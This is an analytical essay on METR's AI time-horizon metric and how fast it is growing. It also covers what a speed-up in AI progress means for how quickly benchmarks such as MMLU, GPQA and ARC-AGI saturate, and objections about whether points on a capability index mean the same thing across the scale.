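METR's time horizon measures an AI model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. If a model succeeds on half of the tasks that take people an hour, its time horizon is one hour, however long the model itself takes.

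METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, gives four months. A blog post, *METR Time Horizons*, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, against threefold before 2024. The pace has therefore about doubled, from 1.6 doublings a year to 3.3. Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration of 40%, which it dated to October 2024.

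The doubling time is less sensitive than the horizons to assumptions about how long people take to complete tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) varied these assumptions in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that lengthens every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether more skilled people had worked on METR's harder tasks, which would affect the doubling time.

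The newest models' horizons are hard to measure. According to a METR progress report (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and the best models now complete most of them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months.

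METR's November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Longer tasks make measurement harder because METR often has to estimate how long people would take instead of timing them. In the update, METR still found exponential improvement in some capabilities, but Newsroom America reports weaker results where the work requires judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

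### How much sooner would models beat a benchmark?

For an unchanged starting gap, doubling the speed of progress halves the time to human level. The table applies the measured speed-ups to MMLU.

| Measure | Change in pace | Speed-up | Fall in time to human level | MMLU's 39 months become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index, 2023 to 2026 | 6 to 14 points a year | 2.3-fold | 57% | 17 months |
| Index, extended back to 2021 | 8 to 15 points a year | 1.9-fold | 47% | 21 months |
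| Time horizon, reported doubling times | 7 to 4 months | 1.75-fold | 43% | 22 months |
| Time horizon, Epoch AI's fit | 40% faster | 1.4-fold | 29% | 28 months |

These changes are substantial but far smaller than the fall in times on the popular charts. Switchboard and MNIST took about 22 years on average, while the six charted language tests released from 2016 onwards took about two. If the gap had stayed the same, AI would have had to progress ten times as fast to produce that difference. The largest speed-up in the table would shorten 22 years to about nine and a half.

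The measured speed-up also came too late to have caused any of the fall on those charts. It came in 2024, and models had beaten all nine charted benchmarks with a usable time by December 2023.

This doesn't rule out an earlier speed-up. The charts start in 1998 but the index starts only in 2023, so AI could have progressed ten times as fast in 2018 as in 2000 and the index wouldn't show it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers a little more of the period, with models from 2019 onwards, and the seven-month doubling time applies to much of that stretch. A fairly steady pace before 2024 would fit the lack of any clear fall in times among the charted benchmarks released from 2018 onwards, though that comparison involves only a handful of tests.

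A speed-up in 2024 should make more recent benchmarks saturate faster. Models reached the expert score on GPQA two to four times as fast as on MMLU, and the measured speed-up is enough to explain the lower end of this range. They were nearly seven times as fast on ARC-AGI-2 as on ARC-AGI-1, so a smaller starting gap or methods carried over from the first test probably contributed too.

Even a real speed-up in AI progress needn't make benchmarks saturate *ever* faster. Suppose every benchmark starts with a gap of 28 index points, and AI gains 6 points a year until September 2024 and 14 a year after that.

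| Released in September | Time to human level |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.7 years |
| 2020 | 4.3 years |
| 2021 | 3.7 years |
| 2022 | 3.1 years |
| 2023 | 2.6 years |
| 2024 | 2.0 years |
| 2025 | 2.0 years |

The saturation times shrink for five years in a row and then level off, although progress sped up only once. They shrink because each later benchmark spends more of its life in the fast period. If the gap stayed the same, the times would keep falling only if progress kept accelerating. The index record of November 2026 may be an early sign of that, but the straight line up to June gives no reason to expect it.

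### Do the points mean the same thing everywhere on the scale?

All of this assumes that a point on the index stands for the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI justifies this assumption, an objection sometimes called the y-axis problem. If one pupil gets six out of ten on a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths but not 50% better. A benchmark may likewise have many tasks at one level of difficulty and few at another, so a small improvement at the first level can raise the score more than a large one at the second. Its scores can rank models without showing how far apart they are.

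Lewis argues that combining benchmarks doesn't remove the problem, because the spacing between models on the index comes from the S-shaped curve. The method assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape and differs only in position and slope. Other shapes can fit the scores equally well but would space the models differently. Without an assumption about the shape, the scores determine only the order of the models.

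The timing of record scores does not depend on how the index is scaled. The record took 18 months to rise from GPT-4's score to o1-mini's, then 11 months to rise from o1-mini's to GPT-5's. Progress therefore sped up unless the second step was less than about 60% as large as the first. On the index, it was nearly 130% as large (13 points against 10). The acceleration could be an artifact of the scale only if the index exaggerated the second step about twofold relative to the first.

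Lewis suggests that a change in the mix of benchmarks might have distorted the measurement. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do best. They also separate models more sharply, with slopes about 1.5 times those of older benchmarks. Steeper slopes don't by themselves make progress look faster, because the method estimates a slope for each benchmark. But if the mix shifted towards the new models' strengths, the measure of "general capability" moved closer to what developers were training for. Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive.

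The speed-up in METR's data doesn't independently answer the objection, because METR's time horizon is one of the 59 benchmarks in the index. Lewis also points out that METR combined a set of very short software tasks with a set of longer ones, and that the horizon began to grow faster around the point where models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would produce the same speed-up. This is a more serious worry for the horizon than for the index, because METR fits one curve across both sets.

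Time horizons have a natural unit, hours of work, which has meaning outside the test but is a poor measure of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. Lewis observes that, in minutes, this one version update was a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined. People sensibly count doublings instead, but then they have to assume that every doubling is an equal step in ability.

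Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

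This correction probably strengthens the case for a speed-up. The formula that Ho and colleagues use to convert capability into time horizons puts GPT-4 at about 4 minutes and o1, from December 2024, at about 46 minutes. So models had crossed most of the easy stretch by the end of 2024, when the horizon was growing more slowly. Each doubling since then has required more improvement, yet doublings have come faster.

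A narrower objection, that the speed-up may be limited to fields like programming and mathematics, is harder to answer. METR's tasks come mainly from software work, and the three measures on which Epoch AI found a speed-up lean towards programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes it easier to train models on them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee.

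Models can be far from that standard and still approach it quickly, so falling short of it is not evidence about pace. Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from index scores are 33 times as long as those on real work inside OpenAI. Naam also claims that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolation predicts. Four months is a short period, but if growth remains slower than predicted, benchmarks made from such work could take much longer to beat than new tests of code or mathematics with the same starting gap on the index.
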